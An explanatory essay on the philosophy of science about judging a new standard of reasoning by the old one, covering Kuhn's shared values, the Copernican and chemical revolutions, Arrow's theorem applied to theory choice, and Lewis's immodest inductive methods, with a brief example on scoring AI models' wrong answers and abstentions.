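# Judging New Standards of Reasoning by the Standards They Replace

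## What is the problem in judging a new standard by the old one?

A standard of reasoning is a rule or weighting that people use to judge beliefs, theories or arguments as better or worse. A jury applies one when it asks for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and scientists apply one when they prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Standards sometimes change, and assessing a proposed change also takes a standard. The old standard, the one in force before the change, is the obvious choice, but it may count against a real improvement. The new standard, the proposed replacement, will usually come out well if judged by itself. The problem is familiar from the philosophy of science. The historian Thomas Kuhn counted values for evaluating research among the things a scientific community shares, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* explains. The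 problem also comes up in the theory of rational choice and in the testing of AI systems.

A standard differs from the beliefs it leads to. Somebody who has seen thirty black ravens may believe that all ravens are black, and her standard determines how many ravens she needs to see first. If she then sees a white one, she drops the belief and keeps the standard. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defines a set of standards as a function from bodies of evidence to opinions, one that its holder expects to lead towards the truth. On this definition, two people with different standards can study the same evidence, reason without error and still disagree. Dandelet (2023), in *Arbitrary switching and concern for truth*, borrows an example from Jane Austen. Elizabeth concludes that Mr Darcy has deliberately wronged Mr Wickham, while her sister Jane thinks the same evidence is too weak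 to support that conclusion. Both want to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, but Jane puts more weight on avoiding error, so she needs more evidence.

### Two theories and two weightings

Two invented theories can illustrate this kind of disagreement. Theory P scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for scope, meaning the range of things it explains. Theory Q scores 5 for accuracy and 9 for scope. Accuracy and scope are epistemic values, features that count in favour of a theory as a theory. Since neither theory leads on both, choosing between them requires deciding how much weight each value gets when they conflict. The old standard weights accuracy at 0.7 and scope at 0.3, and the new standard reverses these weights.

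| Theory | Accuracy | Scope | Total by the old standard | Total by the new standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Each total is a weighted sum. For example, P's 6.8 is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4. A scientist who holds the old standard picks P. She foresees that with the new standard she would pick Q, which is worth 6.2 to her against 6.8 for P, so she concludes that switching would lead her to a worse choice. A colleague who holds the new standard reasons the same way about the old one, which would lead him to pick P, worth 5.2 to him against 7.8 for Q. They agree about every score for accuracy and scope, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

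If w is the weight on accuracy and the rest goes to scope, P's total is 4 + 4w and Q's is 9 − 4w. The two are equal, at 6.5, when w is 0.625, so a modest revision of the old standard's weight on accuracy, from 0.7 to 0.6, would change the choice from P to Q. The weights matter only because P scores higher on accuracy and Q scores higher on scope. A third theory with 8 for accuracy and 9 for scope would do at least as well as P and Q under every weighting, so nobody would need to argue about standards in order to choose it.

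### Three kinds of revision

Some revisions offer a better way to pursue the same aim. Suppose the scientists find that their way of measuring accuracy has underrated Q, and that a better measurement gives it 7 instead of 5. Q's total under the old standard then rises to 7.6, ahead of P's 6.8. The scientist who holds that standard can accept both the new measurement and Q without changing her weights.

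In other cases people keep their aims but change how much weight they give each one. The reversal from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7 is one example. Jane's weights would also change if she adopted Elizabeth's bolder attitude to evidence.

A change of aims goes further than a new weighting. Scientists who used to judge theories by accuracy and scope might come to judge them by their use to engineers, for which the table has no column. The line between the two kinds of change is not sharp, since adding an aim can be described as raising its weight from zero. But in practice, someone who holds the old standard already cares somewhat about scope and knows what more of it would mean, while she may have little grasp of an aim she has never had. People's aims can change through what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls "transformative experiences", which teach people what they could not otherwise know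 and alter their core preferences.

Only a new weighting or a change of aims raises the full problem. Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, describes a model of scientific justification that the philosopher Larry Laudan set out in 1984 in order to reject it. On this model, scientists settle disputes about facts by their shared methods, and disputes about methods by their shared aims. Two people who disagree over a method can therefore check which one gets them more of what they both want. This check relies on some standard of evidence, but one that neither side is proposing to change. The model has nothing above aims, so people who disagree about their aims, or about the balance between them, have nothing further to appeal to.

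Real revisions are not labelled by kind, and the same change can be of different kinds for different people. Developers often rank language models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) objects that this rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". On one test of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, but deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, with one point for each right answer, reverses the order. OpenAI presents penalties for confident errors as a simple fix. That is reasonable for OpenAI, because its published guidelines for its models already rank admitting uncertainty above confident misinformation,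 so the new scoring serves an aim the company had before. For someone who cared only about the number of right answers, the same scoring would be a new weighting that they had no reason to adopt.

People who agree that errors should be penalized can still disagree about how much. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, take off one point for a wrong answer, the same amount that a right answer earns. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, take off four. They also show that if a wrong answer loses k points and silence loses none, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is more than k/(k+1). That threshold is one half for a penalty of one and 80% for a penalty of four, which puts a number on the difference between Elizabeth and Jane. The size of the penalty does not always change which system ranks first. Do Rosario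 and colleagues, whose employer sells one of the three products they compared, found that one product came first at every penalty from one to nine, although another had led on plain accuracy.

### Which standard should do the judging?

Where no shared aim settles the matter, there are three candidates for the standard by which to judge the change.

Advance assessment, the judging of a change before anyone makes it, has to use the old standard because that is the one available at the time. But the old standard's weights are what is in dispute. Schoenfield considers a pill that would change a person's standards of reasoning. The person may grant that she would be perfectly rational after taking it, but she will still refuse, because she does not now expect the new standards to lead her to the truth as reliably as her present ones. This is a good reason to avoid such pills, but she would find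 it just as convincing if her present standards were the worse ones, since she has only those to go by.

People can be unhappy with their own habits of judgement. Dandelet imagines Elizabeth, who regards her boldness as rashness and meets a pedlar with a pill that would make her more careful. It would be odd for her to refuse the pill because it went against her bold inclinations, since her considered standard was already the careful one and the pill would bring her habits into line with it. The hard case is someone like Jane, who endorses the weighting she has, but Dandelet sees a difficulty there too. If Jane thinks her weighting is right for everybody, she must think Elizabeth is making a mistake, and it becomes hard to say that both of them are being reasonable. If she thinks it is right only for people like herself, she needs to explain what about those people makes it right. Either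 way, she can't defend the old standard just by saying that it is hers.

Judging the new standard by its own criteria is also a problem, because it means relying on the approval of someone who has already adopted that standard. The scientist who moves to the new weights will be glad she did, since Q now beats P by 7.8 to 5.2. If her colleague moved the other way, he would be glad too, since P would beat Q by 6.8 to 6.2. Both would approve of their change, so approval alone doesn't show whether a change was an improvement or a loss. The scientist can also predict her approval without finding it persuasive. Jane knows that she would think well of Elizabeth's standard if she came to hold it, but on the view Dandelet is examining, she regards that future opinion as an error.

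The remaining option is a neutral standard, one that belongs to neither side. One natural compromise is to use equal weights, which give P a total of 6 and Q a total of 7. But the defender of P will ask why a weight of 0.5 is better than 0.7, and any answer will rest on some further standard. This is a case of the ancient problem of the criterion, which Sankey traces to the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Anyone who defends a criterion must assume it without argument, argue in a circle, or appeal to another criterion that also needs a defence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that every response to the problem begs the question, including the sceptic's.

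Imre Lakatos had explained how scientists can rationally change their research programmes given some standards. In a 1974 letter to him, quoted by Sankey, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that he could find no explanation of "how standards change rationally (given what?)". Keeping the same standards for ever would not avoid the question, because, as Laudan later argued, a standard that never changes needs a justification as much as one that does. But Schoenfield argues that nobody can justify their basic ways of weighing evidence independently of those ways, and that insisting on such a justification would lead to scepticism about nearly everything. If she is right, both the old standard and the new one lack an independent justification, so its absence doesn't help us choose between them.

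### The vocabulary of decision theory

Philosophers often treat a change of standards as a decision and describe it in terms from decision theory. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A scientist who thinks Q is slightly more likely than not to pass its next test might have a credence of 0.55 that it will. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, and a utility function assigns a utility to every outcome. The totals in the example can serve as utilities. For the scientist with the old standard, ending up with P has a utility of 6.8 and ending up with Q has a utility of 6.2.

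Most decisions have uncertain outcomes. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by one's credence that the option will lead to it, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the option, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the credence in o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory's basic advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

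Suppose the scientist is unsure how accurate Q is. Her credence is 0.8 that its accuracy is 5, as in the table, and 0.2 that it is 8, which would bring Q's total by the old standard to 8.3. The expected utility of choosing Q is then 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 8.3, or 6.62, slightly less than P's 6.8. If her credence in the higher figure were 0.4, the result would be 7.04 and she should choose Q. Her choice changes because her opinion about Q's accuracy changes, while her standard stays the same. The dispute over the weights involves no missing fact of this kind that she could look up.

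Expected utility theory is itself a standard of reasoning, and not everyone accepts it. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), an entry in the same encyclopedia, describes it as the prevailing theory but lists several challenges to it, including that some goods may not be comparable on one scale. Someone who thought this was true of accuracy and scope would reject the totals in the table altogether.

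The move from P to Q gains 2.6 by the new standard and loses only 0.6 by the old one, but this does not show that the change is worth making on balance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, multiplying all of one agent's utilities by a positive number does not change what they mean. If we multiply the old standard's totals by ten, the scientist makes exactly the same choices as before, while her loss grows from 0.6 to 6. Both sets of weights add up to one, which makes the totals look comparable, but that is a convention for writing weights down and does not show that a point means as much to her as to her colleague. The same problem arises in comparing how much two people would gain from the same good. To compare the 2.6 with the 0.6, the two scientists would first have to agree on a common scale, and neither standard provides one.

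## What did Kuhn say about how rival paradigms weigh shared values?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that supporters of rival paradigms each defend their own paradigm by its own standards. By a paradigm he meant the theories, model solutions, methods and values that a scientific community shares. In the essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he put more emphasis on values that both sides accept, and argued that scientists can agree on these values and still choose different theories. If the two sides share most of their values, the old standard may be enough to recommend the new theory, but if each side has only its own standards, a change of paradigm raises the full problem of judging a new standard by an old one.

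### Each side argues from its own paradigm

In ordinary research, which Kuhn calls normal science, scientists choose problems they can expect to solve with their existing concepts and instruments. Their paradigm also gives them ways to tell whether they have succeeded, but these do not help when the paradigm itself is in dispute. Kuhn compares such a dispute to a political revolution. People who want to replace their country's institutions cannot do so through those institutions, and once society has split into camps, the camps recognise no higher authority that could decide between them. In science too, Kuhn writes, "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence."

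Kuhn grants that it is circular to take a paradigm for granted while defending it, but he does not think this makes the arguments worthless. A defender can still show what research would be like for people who adopted the paradigm. This can be very persuasive, though it cannot compel "those who refuse to step into the circle". Kuhn holds that the two sides share some premises and values, but too few to settle the dispute.

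Ernan McMullin (1993), in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, points to a later passage of the book that goes further, where Kuhn says that the criteria for a legitimate problem and an acceptable solution usually shift when the paradigm does. Each paradigm then does fairly well by its own criteria and falls short on a few of its opponent's. The two scientists who disagreed about theories P and Q were in this position, since each scientist's weights favoured their own theory.

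Several philosophers concluded that Kuhn had made science irrational. Imre Lakatos said that Kuhn had turned theory choice into a matter of "mob psychology". Such critics could point to Kuhn's own statements that there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community, and that a historian will find no point at which resistance to a new theory becomes illogical or unscientific. In 1977 Kuhn called these readings a total misunderstanding. He had denied that anyone could prove one paradigm better than another, but not that there are good reasons for preferring one. He had already said so in a postscript to the 1970 edition of the book, where he added that these reasons ultimately decide the matter for the group. In the 1977 essay, he tried to explain what the reasons are and why they leave room for disagreement.

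### Five shared values

Kuhn picks out five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, meaning its consequences agree with experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories about related parts of nature. It should have broad scope, with consequences that reach well beyond what its inventors designed it to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. It should also be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to relationships they had not noticed among known ones. Kuhn thinks these five and others like them give scientists a shared basis for choosing between theories, and he says he agrees entirely with the traditional view on this point.

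The list of shared values does not work as a set of rules because the values are imprecise and can conflict. Scientists can legitimately differ about how to apply a value to a particular case, and one value may favour the old theory while another favours the new one. Ward, in *Disagreement and Values in Science*, adds that scientists and philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list, and gives a current example of imprecision from the study of animal minds. Psychologists who all value simplicity disagree about which explanation is simplest when a monkey hides food from another monkey. Some think the simplest is that the monkey has learned from past rewards to use that spot. Others think it simpler to credit monkeys with something like human thoughts about what others believe, because denying this would leave a large unexplained gap between us and our closest relatives.

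### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Kuhn's main example is the choice astronomers faced after 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the earth and the other planets circle the sun. In Ptolemy's established theory, the sun, moon and planets circled a stationary earth.

According to Kuhn, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn points out that Kepler must have had other reasons for working on the system, since its greater accuracy came only from that work. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, gives Copernicus a slight advantage in accuracy because he used more recent observations, but thinks a Ptolemaic astronomer could have matched him with some adjustments.

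Ptolemy was clearly ahead on consistency. Both systems were free of internal contradictions, but natural philosophers of the day assumed that the earth stood still at the centre, and they used this to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly across the sky. A moving earth contradicted all of these explanations, and Copernicus had no new physics to replace them.

Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's for explaining the general pattern of the planets' movements, such as the way each one periodically seems to stop and go backwards, but calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system. To explain the general pattern, Ptolemy needed two circles per planet, a small one called an epicycle and a larger one that carried it round the earth. Copernicus needed only one, because the backward motion is an effect of watching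 the planet from a moving earth. Kuhn says that this kind of simplicity was vital to Kepler and Galileo, but that ease of calculation was the more natural measure of simplicity for professional astronomers, whose job was to work out positions.

An astronomer in 1600 could therefore accept all five values, apply them competently and still keep Ptolemy's system if he judged simplicity by ease of calculation, or cared more about agreement with the physics of his day than about the number of circles.

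### Oxygen and phlogiston

The chemical revolution of the eighteenth century shows that a single value can favor each of two rival theories. Chemists had explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. As Kuhn describes it, the theory also explained why metals are more alike than their ores. It held that each metal was a different kind of earth combined with phlogiston, which gave the metals their common properties. The theory also explained why the air in a closed vessel loses volume when something burns in it.

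Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which supporters of phlogiston had scarcely tried to do, but it could not explain why the metals were similar. Each theory was more accurate in its own area, so a chemist who wanted to choose by accuracy had to decide first which area was more important. Kuhn says that chemists could and did disagree about this without violating any of the criteria on his list.

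The tables for theories P and Q gave each theory one score for accuracy, but the chemical case suggests that such a score may already depend on a disputed judgment about which observations matter most. The oxygen theory scores higher if the weights of reactants matter most, while the phlogiston theory scores higher if the properties of metals do.

### Two claims about weighting

Readers of Kuhn often treat two claims as one. The first is that individual scientists who share the same values give them different weights. The second is that these weights change when a community changes its paradigm, so people on opposite sides weigh the values differently because of the theories they hold.

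The later texts support the claim about individuals. In the 1970 postscript, Kuhn says that reasons such as accuracy and simplicity work as values, and that people who share these values can apply them differently. In the 1977 essay, as McMullin notes, he traces the differences to a scientist's earlier experience, philosophical views and personality. None of these has to depend on which theory the scientist supports.

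In his 1962 book, Kuhn claimed that criteria shift between paradigms and that the arguments for a paradigm are circular. His 1977 essay keeps only a weak form of this claim. There he says that the values themselves are permanent features of science, provided that the list is short and the descriptions are vague, which is more permanence than his critic Larry Laudan would allow. The way scientists understand and weigh the values does change, but he thinks these changes usually follow a change of theory, are smaller than it, and go largely unnoticed by scientists. If values changed as quickly and completely as theories, he argues, choosing a theory would amount to choosing a set of values, and neither choice could justify the other. McMullin asks whether the stability of the values is a fact about history or something science could not do without, and finds suggestions of both in Kuhn.

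Theories P and Q show why it matters whether weights vary between individuals or come with the paradigm. With the scores given earlier, a scientist prefers Q if her weight on accuracy is below 0.625. If weights vary between individuals from 0.55 to 0.8, those below 0.625 take up Q at once, and their work might raise its accuracy from 5 to 7. Everyone whose weight on accuracy is below about 0.83, which is the whole community, would then have reason to adopt Q without changing standards. But if every supporter of P had a weight of 0.7 because that weight came with the paradigm, none of them would have started work on Q, and the improvement might never have happened.

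Kuhn defends disagreement on similar grounds. Ward explains that Kuhn thinks scientists can find out what a new theory is worth only if some of them develop it before it looks like the better choice. Differences in how people weigh shared values spread the risk by leading a few scientists to try the new theory while the rest continue with the old one.

#### How far does the evidence support each claim?

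Ward discusses a survey in which Samuel Schindler asked natural scientists, social scientists, and historians and philosophers of science how important several values are. Schindler concluded that Kuhn had exaggerated the diversity of opinion, because the three groups ranked the values in roughly the same order. Ward replies that groups can agree on average while their members disagree, and the natural scientists' answers support her. Among them, 48% agreed that a theory must not conflict with any of the relevant data, and 44% disagreed. Half would accept some conflict if the theory unified phenomena that had seemed unrelated, while 35% would not. These figures are good evidence that individuals weigh shared values differently, but showing that rival paradigms do would require a comparison between supporters of rival theories.

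Famous disputes are hard to use for this purpose. Niels Bohr gave great weight to the successful predictions of quantum theory, and Albert Einstein gave more weight to its poor fit with the rest of physics. But Bohr was also defending the new theory and Einstein was resisting it, so the weight each man gave these considerations may have been a cause or a result of his position.

McMullin suggests limiting the claim about paradigms, because Kuhn counted very different events as revolutions. The discovery of X-rays upset physicists' expectations about their equipment but did not change how they assessed theories. The chemical revolution replaced a large theory, yet as far as McMullin can tell, Lavoisier and his opponent Joseph Priestley used the same sorts of criteria, though perhaps weighted differently. Only the Copernican revolution, which took about a century and a half, changed what counted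 as a good theory. Galileo and his followers used measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that the followers of Aristotle considered illegitimate.

Even there, McMullin thinks one can argue that the old standard helped justify the change. Galileo first attacked Aristotle's physics on its own terms. He then presented an alternative that was more consistent and agreed better with observation, and an Aristotelian might be brought to accept these as advantages. On this reading, the new theory's lead on the values both sides shared was large enough to justify some change in the values themselves. McMullin thinks Kuhn leaves open how large a change such a lead could justify.

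### Do the values lead to truth?

Kuhn's answer to the charge of irrationality was that scientists have reasons for their choices and largely share them. Norton thinks this does not meet the charge, and his objection starts from the word "values". People usually care about values for their own sake, but a criterion like simplicity is useful in science only as a means of getting closer to the truth. People may also choose their values freely and agree to differ, whereas which criteria succeed depends on what the world is like. Valuing the entrails of animals, for example, does not make them a good guide to the future. Kuhn discusses at length how scientists weigh the values against each other, but according to Norton he never asks whether following them leads to true theories. Howard Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, similarly finds Kuhn's values "epistemologically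 ungrounded" and thinks they provide only a minimal kind of objectivity.

"Never" is a little too strong, because Kuhn did have a view on the matter. In a passage that McMullin quotes from the essay, Kuhn says that scientists learn their values partly from experience, but that this experience does not justify those values philosophically. Justifying them, he says, would mean solving the problem of induction, the question of what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. He also rejected the idea that successive theories come closer to the truth, and held that science progresses only by solving more puzzles. But this view gives someone with the old weighting no way to find out whether the new one is better, so Norton's objection still holds in that form.

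McMullin agrees with Kuhn that values guide theory choice but thinks Kuhn gave up too soon on justifying them. He treats accurate prediction and explanation as goals of science and the other values as means to those goals. In his view, scientists can justify a means in two ways. They can check whether past theories with that feature went on to predict and explain well, and they can ask why one would expect such a theory to do so. Ideally, each method is a check on the other. Together they don't prove that the values will keep working, but McMullin thinks it is unreasonable to demand proof.

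McMullin's main example is coherence, by which he means that a theory has no assumptions added only to get the right result. Venus and Mercury never appear far from the sun. To reproduce this, Ptolemy had to stipulate that the centres of their epicycles always lie on the line between the earth and the sun, which nothing else in his system explains. In Copernicus's system, both planets circle the sun more closely than the earth does, so they always appear near it. Kepler added that Ptolemy's system contains, for every planet, a circle that takes exactly one year to complete. This is a remarkable coincidence unless the year comes from the earth's own motion. In an earlier book, Kuhn had called the appeal of the new astronomy aesthetic, and so a matter of taste. McMullin replies that a theory which gives the cause of many observed facts is more likely to be true than one which only postulates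 them.

Norton also says that the planets seem to wobble together because we see them from a wobbling platform, but he differs over what makes the argument good. He does not believe in a general rule that simpler or more harmonious theories are more likely to be true. He thinks these features count only where background facts about the subject make them a reliable sign of truth.

McMullin's argument is a good answer to the idea that scientists merely happen to like coherent theories, but it does less to settle how much coherence should count. An astronomer in 1600 could grant that coherence was a sign of truth and still think that a conflict with all of accepted physics was a stronger sign of error. He also had little past evidence to go on, because the best evidence for trusting coherence over the old physics came from the success of the astronomy he was being asked to accept.

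### Could a neutral rule combine the values?

Kuhn denied that there was a neutral rule, or algorithm, that scientists could use to combine the values, taking each theory's standing on every value and producing an overall ranking. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that "no algorithm" can mean two things. Kuhn meant that there are many acceptable rules, each with its own weighting, and no way to single out the right one. But it might also be that no rule is acceptable.

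To examine this possibility Okasha borrows a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. He treats each value as a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst. The rule for choosing theories then corresponds to an electoral system. Arrow proposed four conditions for such a system, which become the following when applied to theories:

- The rule must produce an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate values are (unrestricted domain).
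- If one theory ranks above another on every value, it must rank above it overall (weak Pareto).
- The overall order of two theories must depend only on how they compare with each other on each value, and not on where a third theory stands (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There must be no single value on which a higher rank always guarantees a higher rank overall (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions when there are three or more options. The difficulty is easiest to see with majority rule, which puts one theory above another if the first ranks higher on most of the values. Three invented theories, A, B and C, can serve as an example.

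| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose we compare three rival paradigms on accuracy, simplicity and scope, and rank one above another if it does better on most of these values. A beats B on accuracy and scope, and B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, so A should rank above C. But C beats A on simplicity and scope. The comparisons form a cycle, so majority rule gives no ranking.

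Other rules avoid the circle but break a different condition. Suppose we use only accuracy and simplicity, and award two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If the order is A, B, C on accuracy and B, A, C on simplicity, A and B tie with three points each. Now suppose C overtakes A on simplicity, making that order B, C, A. Then A drops to two points and B wins, which breaks independence because A and B still rank the same way against each other on both values. Another rule ranks theories by accuracy and uses the other values only to break ties. This makes accuracy a dictator, and Okasha thinks it a bad idea when the data contain errors, because the theory that fits such data most closely has often fitted the errors too.

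If the theorem applies to science, Kuhn was too optimistic, because he thought there were many acceptable general rules and there are none. Some choices still avoid a circle. A theory that ranks first on every value wins, and majority rule satisfies all four conditions when there are only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's own examples. Okasha thinks the problem remains, because scientists often compare more than two, as when they assess many models of climate change.

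#### Can every ranking occur?

Michael Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objects to the first condition, unrestricted domain, which requires a rule for choosing theories to handle every conceivable set of rankings. He argues that the rule doesn't need to handle them all, because a theory could not have been simpler than it is, whereas a voter could have preferred a different candidate. If Copernicus's theory needs fewer circles than Ptolemy's, no observation could have changed that, though the data might have favoured either theory on accuracy. Three theories can be ranked in six ways without ties, so accuracy and simplicity together give 36 combinations, but only six if the simplicity ranking is fixed.

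Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, concedes that he had overlooked this and that the condition is too strong. But he argues that the danger remains, because mathematicians have proved results like Arrow's for many smaller sets of rankings. Morreau also says that some variants of the theorem apply in his own simplified model of science. Majority rule can still fail even when some of the rankings are fixed. If the orders on simplicity and scope are always those in the table, the data can still put A first, B second and C third on accuracy, and the majority preferences then form a circle again.

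Okasha reports a partial result by the economist John Weymark for two values that rank theories without ties, where one value's ranking is fixed. Some rules then satisfy Arrow's other three conditions, but among any three theories, a single value decides the order of at least one pair. Suppose A is simpler than B, and B is simpler than C. A rule could always put C last and order A and B by accuracy. This rule meets the three conditions, but it would keep C last however well C fitted the data. So Morreau refutes Okasha's original argument against Kuhn, but this doesn't show that there are many rules a scientist would want to use.

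*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* (2017) defends Kuhn on other grounds, arguing that the threat to rational choice disappears if we take seriously what he said about the role of subjective factors alongside the shared values.

#### Is there more to go on than rankings?

Okasha had suggested another way to avoid Arrow's result, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen. Rankings show that one theory is simpler than another but not by how much, and they don't let us compare a gain in simplicity with a loss of accuracy. If we can measure the values and make some comparisons between them, Arrow's result no longer follows.

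Statisticians weigh simplicity against accuracy when they choose a curve to fit data. One popular method, the Akaike criterion, takes the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the curve makes the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. The curve with the highest score is chosen. Suppose that a straight line, with two parameters, has a log-likelihood of −20, and a parabola, with three, has −19.5. The line scores −22 and the parabola −22.5, so the criterion selects the line. If the parabola's log-likelihood were −18, it would score −21 and be selected instead. The criterion thus sets how much accuracy must improve to justify a less simple curve, since each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than one.

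With measurements like these, many rules satisfy Arrow's conditions. Okasha says that avoiding Arrow's impossibility result therefore seems to bring back Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no obvious way to choose among them. He leaves open whether further arguments might single one out, as supporters of the Akaike criterion believe they have done for their particular problem.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, doubts that scientists often have such information. They can measure a curve's simplicity by counting its parameters, but in the 1940s biologists disagreed about whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Scientists may only be able to rank theories by fruitfulness, not measure how fruitful each one is. Even where they can measure two values, Stegenga thinks it makes no sense to say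 that simplicity supports one theory over another twice as strongly as fruitfulness does.

He raises a similar doubt about Bayesian methods, another of Okasha's examples. A Bayesian multiplies a theory's prior probability, or how likely it seemed before the evidence, by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. This rule is definite, but it does not include Kuhn's values. If simplicity and scope help determine the prior probability, scientists still need a rule for combining them, and Arrow's problem arises again.

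Okasha accepts that the way out works only in some cases, but he corrects Stegenga's assumption that the values must share a scale. Each value can have its own scale, as long as that scale has a true zero and no negative scores, because we can then compare percentage gains and losses. For instance, if we multiply the scores together, theory P, with 8 for accuracy and 4 for scope, gets 32, and Q, with 5 and 9, gets 45. Doubling every score for scope changes these to 64 and 90 and leaves the order the same. We can still weight the values. If we raise the original accuracy scores to the power 0.7 and the original scope scores to the power 0.3 before multiplying, P gets about 6.5 and Q about 6.0, which reverses the order. So Kuhn's disagreement over weights remains even when the values can be measured this way. Stegenga thinks they usually can't be, and in those cases Okasha's original puzzle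 about how to combine them remains.

#### Grades in place of rankings

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes something between rankings and measurements. Scientists would give each theory a grade on each value, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair or Poor, much as they already do when reviewing grant applications. They wouldn't have to say how far apart the grades are. He combines the grades using Majority Judgment, which the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. This method gives each theory its median grade. If two theories tie, it compares the grades on either side of the median and ranks a theory higher if those grades are better or closer together.

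Boyer-Kassem imagines the grades that an astronomer might have given around 1600, using the number of circles as the measure of simplicity.

| Value | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Both theories have a median of Good. Ptolemy's remaining grades, Good and Fair, are closer together than Copernicus's Very Good and Bad, so Ptolemy wins. If the astronomer gives simplicity double weight by counting its grade twice, Ptolemy has two Goods and two Fairs, while Copernicus has two Very Goods, a Good and a Bad, so Copernicus wins.

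Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. Only Majority Judgment also meets a further requirement he adds, which limits the effect of a mistaken grade when two theories have opposite strengths. This partly counts against Kuhn, since it singles out one method of combining the values. But the astronomer's choice depends on the weights, which the method takes as given, and Kuhn's claim still holds for weights and grades.

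The proposal also assumes that a grade of Good for simplicity means the same level of merit as a Good for accuracy. Stegenga's doubts about comparing values apply to this assumption. A scientist's paradigm could also influence the grades. The grade of Bad for consistency reflects a conflict with Aristotle's physics, and an astronomer who expected that physics to be abandoned might have given a higher grade.

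Kuhn wrote that there is no standard higher than the assent of the community, but it is not always clear what a community's verdict is. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which three scientists grade two theories as Good or Fair on each of three values. If each scientist first combines her own grades, and the group then combines the three results, the first theory gets Good and the second Fair. If the group first agrees on a grade for each value and then combines those grades, the results are reversed. Boyer-Kassem recommends combining each scientist's grades first in most cases, because each scientist can then keep her own weights and her own understanding of what the values mean.

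## Can a standard of reasoning recommend its own replacement?

In Kuhn's account, no neutral rule tells scientists how much weight to give each criterion for choosing a theory, but a scientist who is offered new weights can still ask whether her old ones favour the change. The philosopher David Lewis studied the same kind of question about rules for learning from evidence. He argued that nobody can fully trust a rule if a rival looks more accurate when judged by that rule, and that a rule that passes this test may still be a bad one.

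### Immodest methods

Lewis uses the term "inductive method" for a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief. People want an accurate method, but they can't tell which one is most accurate unless they already know the facts they are trying to estimate. The best they can do is pick the one with the highest estimated accuracy, and making that estimate requires an inductive method. Lewis compares them to a shopper choosing among consumer magazines that all rank consumer magazines as well. The shopper would need to know which magazine to read in order to find out which one to read.

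Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Suppose someone fully trusts a method by whose estimate a rival is more accurate. She should believe that estimate and switch to the rival. If the rival's estimates favour yet another method, she should switch again, and she can stop only when she reaches an immodest one. Lewis concludes that stable trust requires immodesty.

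A standard's recommendation of itself is far from sufficient reason to trust it. Lewis borrows an example of a fortune-teller who says she has investigated whether her crystal ball gives reliable answers. She looked into the ball and saw the answer "Yes".

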